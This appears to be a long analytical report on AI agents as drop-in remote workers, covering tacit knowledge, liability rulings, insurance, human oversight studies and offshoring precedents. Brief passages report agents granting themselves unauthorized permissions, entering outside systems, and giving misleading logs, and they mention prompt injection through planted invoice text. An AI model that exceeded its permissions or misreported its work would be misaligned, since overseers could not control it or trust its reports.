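Some skills can't be put into words but leave plenty of records. An employee who chases unpaid bills may know how to word a third reminder so that the customer pays and orders again, though she probably couldn't explain how. But the firm has her emails, the payment dates and the later orders, and a model could learn from them which wording worked. More data would give models this kind of knowledge, as long as it includes the results as well as the emails.

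Local facts are different because people can usually state them but haven't written them down. Friedrich Hayek used them to argue against central economic planning in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He wrote about knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. He argued that a planner could not collect all such facts, partly because they keep changing.

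The importer's clerk needed local knowledge to explain why an invoice listed 40 chairs and the delivery note listed 38. Suppose the warehouse supervisor knows that this supplier packs 38 chairs to a truck and always sends the rest a day later. He could explain this in one sentence, but nobody has asked him. An agent could not learn about the second truck from other firms' data or work it out with greater intelligence, because the documents fit a missing delivery or a billing error just as well. The agent needs access to the supervisor or the loading dock, and must keep it in case the supplier changes trucks. The requirements that agents often missed in AA-Briefcase, by contrast, were written in the source files.

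The sociologist Harry Collins described a further kind of knowledge in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He contrasted balancing on a bicycle, which a machine can do, with riding one in traffic, which depends on conventions about who gives way. These conventions differ between countries and change over time. Collins thought such knowledge belongs to a social group. He thought a person can acquire it only by living among the group's members, and he saw no way to give it to a machine.

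In an office, for example, "nearly there" might mean that a draft needs two small corrections when one partner says it, but a rewrite when another does. A junior employee learns this by working with them and occasionally getting it wrong. If Collins is right, more data and access would not be enough for an agent, because it would have to take part in the team's life and the team would have to treat it as a member.

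Collins now looks too pessimistic about the conventions of society at large. Language models have learned much of ordinary etiquette from text without belonging to any group, and they can write a tactful letter of condolence. His view is more plausible for a team of eight people, whose habits appear in only a few thousand messages and change whenever somebody leaves.

### The customer-support study

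The best evidence that AI can pick up unstated skill comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). The study covered 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that followed each chat and suggested replies. The workers could edit or ignore the suggestions and remained responsible for the conversation. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it.

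With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained far more, about 30%. New workers with two months on the job and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months and no assistant. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. (The researchers' first estimates, in 2023, were 14% on average and 34% for novices.)

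Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant was spreading what the best workers knew. From past conversations, a model can learn which habits lead to a solution, even if the good workers could never describe them. That would explain why novices gained most, since the best workers were getting suggestions that resembled what they already did. Two further results support this reading. Less skilled workers began to write more like highly skilled ones. And when the software failed, workers who had used it were still more productive than before they got it, so they had apparently learned something and were not just copying suggestions.

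Part of the gain may have come from better English. The assistant improved the workers' English, especially that of staff outside the United States, and GPT-3 could write fluently without learning from the company's best people. Better English alone might make novices sound more like experts. The study is convincing evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence of how much of the help came from colleagues' tacit knowledge.

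*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment that also suggests an AI assistant helps. Customer-service workers at the Chinese company Alibaba used the assistant mainly at the start of each chat, to diagnose the problem and propose a solution. They also replied faster later in the chat and took a larger part in the conversation, while customers wrote shorter and simpler messages. The assistant seems to have improved how workers ran the whole conversation, although this could come from a better diagnosis at the start rather than from experts' habits.

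Customer support is close to ideal for learning unstated skills. The company has a written record of each conversation and can tell whether the problem was solved, and thousands of people deal with similar problems. Even there, the assistant sometimes had no suggestions on a topic because it had too few examples. The importer's clerk writes one report a month, so after five years the firm has only 60, and it may not know which were good.

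The supply of examples is also at risk. The best workers increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though these made their work slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if these workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant will be less able to solve new problems. A company that replaced the workers entirely would lose this source of examples. Its agents would have to discover new solutions themselves, which might be feasible in customer support because the results are easy to see.

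### Recording employees at work

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain pays people to record themselves doing long tasks. Meta began recording its own employees in April 2026. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, citing Reuters, reports that Meta was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on the computers of its US staff. The tool captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work programs and took occasional screenshots. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. Meta said it would not use the data to judge anyone's performance.

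Employees objected to the recording. At first they could not opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training*. Meta's chief technology officer had also announced that agents would eventually do most of the work, and the company planned to cut a tenth of its workforce starting May 20. By early June more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition, and Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

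Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that Meta paused the program later that month because the whole company had been able to see sensitive data from it. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the program as suspended. None of these reports includes measurements of whether the recordings improved Meta's agents, so the episode is evidence about how hard such data is to collect, not how valuable it is.

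Meta's stated examples, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, are about operating a computer, which agents could already do well by April. Recordings could be more useful for learning how people organize their work, such as which files an accountant opens before she trusts a total. But they would miss most local facts. For example, a recording might show the importer's clerk leaving an invoice unpaid until Thursday and then paying it in full, but it would miss the supervisor telling her at the loading dock that the last two chairs had arrived.

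Meta's experience is some evidence against Bricken's view, quoted in Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that data on white-collar tasks is "sufficiently easy to collect". Meta had the engineers, the computers and the legal right to monitor its own equipment, but still had to stop within about two months. An AI developer could avoid some of the trouble by paying volunteers, but volunteers doing sample tasks would not show how a particular firm works.

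Other companies are asking employees for their knowledge more directly. *Tacit Knowledge Management with Generative AI* (2026) reports that leading Japanese firms have begun pilot projects that use AI to draw out and pass on workplace know-how, after earlier projects that dealt mostly with knowledge that was already explicit. An AI interviewer could ask the warehouse supervisor about the chairs if it had some indication that they were worth asking about. He might also say less if he expected his answers to help the firm do without him.

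### An agent and a new hire

The objection from unwritten knowledge is strongest today when it is limited to knowledge specific to one firm, since AI can learn skills that nobody can state. Much of what makes an experienced employee more valuable than an equally clever newcomer is local, changes often and isn't recorded in any file. A better model doesn't help if it never receives the fact it needs. Copying the model across firms also helps little, because a fact about one firm, unlike skill with Excel, is useful only to that firm.

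The best reply is that a new employee doesn't know about the second truck either. She finds out within a few months by asking people, listening and making mistakes. Firms also often survive the departure of experienced staff. An agent with the same access to people could learn in the same way, and it could also read all of the company's past messages. Lacking tacit knowledge would then delay an agent for about as long as it delays a new employee, or less.

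This reply depends on continual learning, since an agent that forgets the supervisor's explanation must ask him again every month. It also works better for one job than for many. A new clerk can learn how the firm works because the supervisor and the manager are still there to tell her. If the firm replaced all three with agents in the same year, anything they knew but had not recorded would be lost. This is a bigger problem for forecasts in which AI takes over a large share of remote jobs within a year or two than for forecasts of gradual replacement.

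A trial could settle much of the disagreement. Several firms would give agents and new hires the same jobs for six months, with equal access to files, meetings and colleagues. Each month, the firms would test both groups on assignments that depend on unrecorded facts. For comparison, some agents would start each month with an empty memory, and others would receive complete recordings of the work but could not question anyone.

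If the agents with memory improved as fast as the new hires, the objection would be wrong, at least for replacing one worker at a time. If the agents with only the recordings did equally well, the problem would have been a lack of data. If agents could question colleagues and remember the answers but still fell behind on judgments such as what "nearly there" means, that would be evidence for Collins. The firms would then have to repeat the trial with four of a team's eight members replaced, because an agent that learns well from seven experienced colleagues might learn much less from four.

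## Who answers for an agent's work

Suppose an agent passed such a trial and learned the furniture importer's habits as well as a new clerk would. If it then paid a supplier twice, the manager could correct it but do little else. A human clerk who paid twice would have to explain herself and could lose her job if she kept doing it. If she had stolen the money, the importer could sue her. An accountant or a nurse who behaves badly enough can also lose the license needed to practice anywhere.

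The clerk has a salary and a reputation to protect, so she has her own reasons to take care when nobody is watching, and her employer benefits from that care as well as from her output. An agent has no salary or reputation to protect, and if the importer cancels the subscription, the loss falls on the company selling the agent.

People with a lot to lose still make careless mistakes, and a developer might train an agent to check payments more carefully than a tired clerk does. But however careful the agent is, somebody has to bear the loss when it gets something wrong.

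### When an agent misinforms a customer

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said travelers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund part of the fare.

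Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

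A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but a German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users can check the summaries themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same view of firms that use agents. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for what an agent does just as it is for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance itself is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

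China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's developer. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the chatbot gave the user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right and promised ¥100,000 if it was not. The court held that developers must take reasonable measures and warn users about errors, but need not guarantee that every answer is correct.

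Both cases depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care, so they are more alike than they look. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, whereas the user in Hangzhou asked a general-purpose app about a campus that the app's company did not run. A firm that uses an agent in its own customer service is in Air Canada's position. The AI system itself was not held responsible in any of these cases.

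The firm might then try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People harmed by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But only individuals can bring such claims, so the directive would not help the importer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) adds that the directive covers harm to people, not lost money, and reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by an AI agent.

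The European Commission also proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers were split over reviving such rules. For now, a firm's best protection against a vendor's faulty agent is probably its contract with the vendor.

### Agreements and licensed work

An agent may also make promises on its employer's behalf. Suppose the importer's agent emails the Danish supplier and agrees to pay for 40 chairs, although only 38 have arrived. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that the importer may be bound even if it never authorised the agent to agree to this. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a promise can bind a firm if the firm's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that whoever made the promise was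 entitled to. Here, the agent wrote from an email address that the supplier has dealt with for years, and the importer chose to let the agent use it.

Even if the promise does not change the contract, the supplier might have a claim because it relied on what the agent wrote. Moffatt won on similar grounds when the tribunal awarded damages for a careless misstatement, without deciding that the chatbot had made a contract. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, held that an AI system cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, so the ¥100,000 promise did not bind the developer. A promise to pay for two more chairs is much more believable than that one.

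A firm can sometimes disown a false statement before it does much damage. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that in April 2025 a support bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. One of Cursor's founders publicly denied that the rule existed. A firm has more trouble withdrawing a promise once a supplier has shipped goods because of it.

Some work, such as prescribing drugs, auditing a listed company or representing a client in court, legally requires a license. These rules usually govern who decides or signs, not who prepares the work. In the tax trial reported in May, for example, accountants corrected returns that a system had drafted. A licensing rule can therefore keep professionals involved even as a firm employs fewer of them.

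Newer laws require human review even where no professional license exists. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since September 30, 2026. A designated and qualified person must review an AI system's output and document the review before Italian police can rely on that output in a decision that affects someone. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk AI system if the omission endangers life or safety. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses in areas such as employment and education, also require human oversight, but the EU has postponed many of these rules to December 2027.

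None of this would stop the importer from replacing its clerk, since matching invoices to delivery notes requires no license.

### What insurers cover

A firm that answers for its agents will want insurance. Most policies that cover AI do so by accident, because they neither mention nor exclude it. The insurance broker Aon puts more than 90% of insured AI risk in this "silent" category, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times.

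Insurers are now preparing to remove some of this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Jergler (2026) explains in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and few customers have one in their policies so far.

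These particular exclusions matter less for office work than the number suggests, because a clerk's mistakes mostly cause financial losses rather than injuries. Professional liability insurance, which covers bad advice and botched work, is more relevant. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents a critical detail in a patient's record. If the doctor reads the note and misses the error, her malpractice policy should pay. If the note triggers a prescription without anyone reading it, no professional has made a mistake, and it is unclear whether the policy applies. A firm that removes people from a task may therefore lose some of its insurance coverage.

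Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. The Lloyd's of London market launched policies in May 2025 through the startup Armilla for firms sued over an AI product that performed badly, PYMNTS reports. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell plans to insure small American businesses against agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval or send money to the wrong place, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

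Cowbell's policy is close to what the importer would need. But Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose. Such policies suit an agent with one fixed task better than a drop-in worker, whose duties change from month to month.

Insurers treated cyberattacks in much the same way. Ordinary policies at first covered them without mentioning them, then insurers added exclusions and sold separate cyber insurance. If insurers do the same with AI, insurance will make agents more expensive and delay their adoption at some firms, but it probably won't keep agents out of office work permanently.

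### Passwords and permissions

The clerk has a password to the accounting system and permission to make payments, and an agent that took over her job would need both. Someone could then mislead it through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in an invoice. Fraudsters deceive people with fake invoices too, but each clerk is suspicious of different things. Text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the copies at other firms.

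An agent can also exceed its instructions without anyone deceiving it. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic disclosed before selling shares to the public that models had been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". The company also warned that agents may pursue a goal in a way that fits their instructions but not what the user wanted. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without authorization.

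The importer can reduce these risks by giving the agent fewer permissions than the clerk had. For example, the agent might prepare payments while the manager approves each one. This protects the bank account, but the agent is then no longer a drop-in replacement, because the manager now does part of the clerk's job.

### One supervisor for many agents

The rulings on chatbots hold a firm responsible for its AI system without requiring an employee behind each reply, so they don't support the view of some skeptics that accountability will keep a person in every job. Firms already answer for their software and often for their contractors. A firm can pay for small mistakes. Air Canada could settle quite a few claims of C$812 for the cost of having someone read every chat, although a chatbot with one wrong rule may repeat it to thousands of customers.

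Outside work that the law reserves for people, a firm could make one manager responsible for fifty agents. Managers already answer for whole teams, but a manager with ten employees relies on each of them to take care, partly because each has something to lose. With ten agents, she may be the only person who suffers if the work is wrong, and she can protect herself only if she can find the mistakes.

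In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the people who designed it.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also tolerated the clogged filters that started the trouble. Elish argued that the operators got most of the blame even though others had shaped what they could see and do, but she did not claim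 that the operators had done nothing wrong.

She saw the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

An office supervisor could end up in the same position if her employer gives her more work to approve than she can read. Research on human review suggests this is a real danger. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company each supervised a computer-use agent on three tasks at once. They could edit its plan, watch its screen and take over.

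| Task | Attempts that finished | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List a website's tuna appetizers | 10 | 5 |
| Compare the cost of annual and daily aquarium tickets | 12 | 10 |

Together, person and agent got 16 of the 31 attempts wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but only two were in the cart.

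Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a better display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants in the final study found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. The researchers concluded that the usual summary of an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

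These studies were small and used an agent much weaker than those of late 2026, though a stronger agent's mistakes can be harder to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a study that found the same overconfidence among 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of problems specific to that code.

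Requiring approval for every step may make review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests from an agent stop reading them closely. People also tend to agree more readily with a decision they see before forming their own view. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the problem grows with the number of agents and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. A manager who approves two hundred payments a day could count legally as a safeguard while providing very little protection.

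How many agents one person can answer for depends on how much of their work she has to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems had nearly the same accuracy when working alone, but people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's to reach 76% reliability. If reviewing a piece of work takes half as long as doing it, one full-time reviewer could cover about seven workers' output with the first system and about five workers' with the second. Reaching 99% reliability would presumably take much more review.

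Most of this evidence comes from experiments. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that research on oversight consists largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. A supervisor whose job is at stake might check more carefully than a volunteer checking aquarium prices, who loses nothing by being wrong.

The accountants in the tax trial are a better example of real accountability, because they were professionals correcting drafts of returns they could have prepared themselves. The gain they reported would let two accountants do the work of three. That would be a large saving for an accounting firm, but much smaller than if one person could answer for fifty agents.

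## Offshoring and remote contracting as a precedent

Offshoring, the movement of work to another country, is the closest precedent for the drop-in remote worker. From the late 1990s, the internet gave American firms access to millions of educated people who earned much less than Americans and whom the firms could reach only through a screen. The furniture importer could have replaced its clerk with someone in Manila or Bangalore, who could have learned the job, asked a colleague about the two missing chairs and remembered the answer. Offshoring therefore shows how fast firms hand over jobs when the remote worker's basic ability is not the main obstacle.

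### Blinder's forecast

In 2006, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder argued that so many service jobs might leave rich countries that the change would amount to a "new industrial revolution". Judging only by industry, he guessed that 42–56 million American jobs, or 30–40% of the total, might be offshorable. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) replaced this guess with ratings of 817 occupations and lowered the share that could be offshored within a decade or two to 22–29%. Blinder kept that range in the 2009 journal version. These figures count jobs that could move, and he expected far fewer to move in practice but did not estimate how many. The research firm Forrester predicted that about 3.4 million service jobs would leave the United States by 2015.

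Blinder considered a job offshorable if its service could reach the user electronically, over a long distance, with little loss of quality. The difficulty of the work did not matter, so he counted many scientists' jobs as offshorable but not taxi drivers' jobs. He and an assistant read each occupation's description in the O*NET database and sorted the occupations into four groups.

| Where the work has to happen | Examples | US jobs in 2004 | Share of jobs |
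|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Data entry keyers, computer programmers | 8.2 million | 6% |
| Near colleagues, who could all be abroad | Factory workers, credit analysts | 20.7 million | 16% |
| Near colleagues, who must be in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million | 7% |
| At a particular place in the US | Child care workers, doctors | 92.6 million | 71% |

The first two groups make up 22% of jobs, and all three make up 29%. Only 6% are jobs that a person could do from anywhere, the kind most like those in forecasts of drop-in workers. Dingel and Neiman later estimated that people can do 37% of jobs from home. Part of the difference comes from what seemed possible in 2007. Blinder assumed that software engineers had to be near their colleagues and that college teaching over a screen was much worse than teaching in person, though he suggested the latter might be wishful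 thinking. In 2020, colleges around the world taught over screens for months.

Blinder's ratings were subjective, but a more mechanical method had given strange results. The economist Lori Kletzer had judged how tradable a job was by how geographically concentrated it was within the United States, which made lawyers and judges 96% tradable and data entry keyers 7%. For *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2009), Blinder and Krueger later surveyed households and had professional coders rate the jobs. All their measures put the offshorable share at roughly 25%, so Blinder was at least not alone in his estimate of what could move.

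### What happened to the jobs he listed

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's ratings with ten years of job growth in 414 occupations and found no statistically significant relationship. The occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable grew about as fast as the others. Across all occupations, the share of people working at home rose only from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, but during the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with high ratings. Firms seem to have used the new technology mainly to let their American employees work from home.

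Ozimek was an economist at Upwork, which published the report and earns its money from remote work, so it had an interest in showing that remote work does Americans no harm. His result also does not show that little work went abroad. Demand for software grew so much that American firms could send a lot of programming to India and still hire more programmers at home. According to the industries' own associations, India's technology and outsourcing companies employed more than five million people in 2024, and Philippine call centers and back offices employed about 1.8 million. Many of them served American clients. (These totals come from before the agents of 2026, so they cannot show whether AI has begun to take this work.)

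The other evidence on outcomes is early, but it supports the same conclusion. The published version of *Alternative measures of offshorability* reports that offshorability had no systematic effect on wages or on the chance of a layoff. Blinder, one of its two authors, had no obvious reason to want this result. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *Characteristics of offshorable jobs* that offshore workers hold down American pay even if no firm ever hires them, because employers know they are available. If this effect existed in the 2000s, it was probably too small or too uneven for the survey used in *Alternative measures* to detect.

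Blinder was estimating the potential for offshoring, so none of this refutes him. Ozimek calls the ratings a "risk" of offshoring, but Blinder had warned readers not to treat them as probabilities, though many people did. The same caution applies to Dingel and Neiman's 37%.

### When a task moves

Economists have a simple rule for which work goes abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, described production as a large number of tasks that a firm can place in different countries. A firm sends a task abroad when the saving in wages is greater than the extra cost of doing the task at a distance. In symbols, task $i$ moves when

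$$w > \beta\, t(i)\, w^*,$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage at home and $w^*$ the wage abroad. The term $t(i)$ shows how much extra labor the task takes at a distance, and $\beta$ is a general cost of working at a distance that falls as communication improves.

Suppose the importer pays $30 an hour at home and could pay $10 abroad. If data entry takes 1.2 times as much labor abroad, work that takes an hour at home costs $12 there, so the importer offshores it. Settling a dispute with a supplier might take four times as much labor abroad, because the worker has to ask about things that everyone in the office knows. The same hour of work would then cost $40, so the importer keeps that task at home. If better communication then lowers $\beta$ by 30%, the cost falls to $28 and the importer offshores that task too.

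A firm also has to find a contractor, negotiate terms and change its procedures before it saves anything. If this costs the importer $50,000 and offshoring saves it $18 an hour on data entry, it has to offshore almost 2,800 hours of work to break even, which is well over a year for one clerk. A bank with hundreds of clerks could recover that sum quickly, which is one reason offshoring began with large companies.

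An agent may be so cheap that its price hardly matters, which seems to imply that every task should move. But much of the cost of distance is the time of employees who stay, and they earn the wage at home. For an agent, the rule is better written as

$$w h_i > a_i + w s_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours an employee would need for the task, $a_i$ is what the agent costs, and $s_i$ is the number of hours that colleagues spend explaining the task, checking the result and repairing it. If a task takes an employee ten hours at $30 an hour and the agent takes up four hours of her colleagues' time, the agent is worth using as long as it costs less than $180.

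An agent shares some of an offshore worker's costs and escapes others.

| Cost | Offshore worker | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the task | Somebody has to explain it | The same |
| Learning the firm's habits | Takes months, then lasts | May need the explanation again |
| Trust | The worker has a job and a reputation to lose | The firm has only its contract with the vendor |
| Time zones | A question may wait overnight | None |
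| Hiring and turnover | Recruiting and training replacements | Small, though a new version may behave differently |
| Price as demand grows | Wages rise | Price for a given ability has been falling |

Most of the offshoring problems that an agent avoids are easy for an employer to quantify. The problems it shares with offshore workers depend on how much of the firm's knowledge is written down, and an agent may have more trouble learning and gaining trust than a person in Manila would.

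Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg also found that low-skilled workers at home can gain when some low-skilled tasks move abroad. Offshoring lowers firms' costs, so they can expand and hire more people for the tasks that remain. This may help explain why Ozimek found no effect on job growth. But this gain depends on people still doing some of the work, so it would disappear in an occupation where agents did everything.

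### Baldwin's telemigrants

In his 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval*, the economist Richard Baldwin predicted that "telemigrants", people who live in one country and work remotely for offices in another, would compete for service jobs in rich countries. He expected working across borders to become much easier soon, because machine translation would remove the language barrier, better video would make remote colleagues seem present, and freelance platforms would make them easy to find. He thought this would happen faster than people were prepared for, while software was also automating office work.

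A year later, the pandemic forced firms to make many of the changes that telemigration requires. They moved meetings to video and conversations to chat programs, and managers learned to supervise people remotely. Baldwin was clearly right that people could do office work outside the office. Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues point out in a study of remote work that remote jobs can be easier to offshore because people can do them from anywhere.

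It is harder to establish whether the work then moved abroad. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg noted that American imports of business, professional and technical services had already grown by more than 66% in real terms between 1997 and 2004, but they warned that some trade in tasks leaves no record. Customs doesn't record the work of an accountant in Manila who corrects a spreadsheet for a colleague in Chicago. Domestic remote work became ordinary within months, while foreign competition for the same jobs has been much less visible. Firms seem to have adapted more quickly to workers they never saw in person than to hiring, paying and trusting people abroad.

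Baldwin expected machine translation to help foreign workers, but it also competes with them. Translation is now the work on Upwork most exposed to AI.

### What AI has done to freelance work

Freelance platforms should show the effects of AI early, because a client can stop buying a service without dismissing anyone. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers who won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They rated each job category's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that a language model could cut to half the time or less without loss of quality. Photography scored 2%, accounting 20% and legal translation 80%. They compared how demand changed in exposed and unexposed categories after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

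The number of contracts won by freelancers in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% relative to those in unexposed categories, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. For a freelancer with average exposure, the 7% estimate implies a fall of only about 2%. The true fall may be larger, because the sample leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026.

Siddiq and Zhang also examined what clients look for. They predicted each freelancer's contracts from the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and price, and measured how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed categories, the combined contribution of the first three fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed categories, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Some of the fall is mechanical, because the four contributions have to add up to demand, which was itself falling. The rise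 in price's contribution is more informative because it went against that decline.

A higher price can also be a sign of quality, so Siddiq and Zhang checked whether clients had moved toward cheaper freelancers. They had, although the shift was statistically significant only in the last four quarters. This is probably because clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, which gives them less reason to pay for an excellent record.

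These effects are modest given that chatbots had been available for more than three years, but the data end in March 2026. In February 2026, the best agents could complete only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The study therefore mostly measures the effects of clients and freelancers using AI as a tool, and it is weak evidence about the effects of later agents, which reportedly complete ten times as many projects.

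A newer study, *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), compares what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork, across 63 kinds of work. All six researchers work at OpenAI or Upwork, which have a stake in the answer. In 43 of the 63 kinds, the data fit simple substitution, in which work that is common on ChatGPT lost its share of Upwork postings or work that is uncommon there gained share. If ChatGPT use were unrelated to changes in Upwork share, roughly half would have fit. Chin and colleagues emphasize that there is no simple pattern of substitution, and the 20 exceptions support them, but a reader could equally emphasize the two thirds that fit.

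Content writing is the clearest case. It makes up about 14% of the ChatGPT conversations in their sample, and postings for it fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Data entry, which Blinder had given the highest possible offshorability rating, lost about a fifth of its share between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while video and animation gained.

Chin and colleagues also found that clients offer about 52% more for fixed-price projects that involve AI than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates for AI work were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. So AI projects seem to be larger but pay about the same per hour. In its annual workforce report, Upwork (2026) claims that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour. Most of that premium may reflect who does such work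 and in which fields, since the gap in posted rates nearly vanished when Chin and colleagues compared similar jobs. Upwork also found that contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%.

Shares of postings can't show whether the whole market is shrinking. In *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, Ovcharenko (2026) counted 448,118 postings in the second quarter, 14.2% fewer than in the first. It was the fourth quarterly fall in a row. Postings for fixed-price jobs above $5,000 fell by 18.8%, more than for any smaller job size. Ovcharenko runs GigRadar, a company that serves Upwork freelancers. The count doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms.

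AI can also lower a freelancer's pay without doing any of the work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh. One, who does search engine optimization and social media marketing, said that when she asks clients why they offer less, they answer, "I can do this with AI, too." In EPI's account, offshore workers were the source of this kind of pressure, but here an offshore worker faces it. Another freelancer said that his community once refused to design a logo for less than five dollars and that people now charge one to three. He first blamed inexperienced newcomers, then design templates and AI. Only three of the people interviewed described price pressure directly, so the study shows how it works but not how common it is.

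### How far the precedent applies

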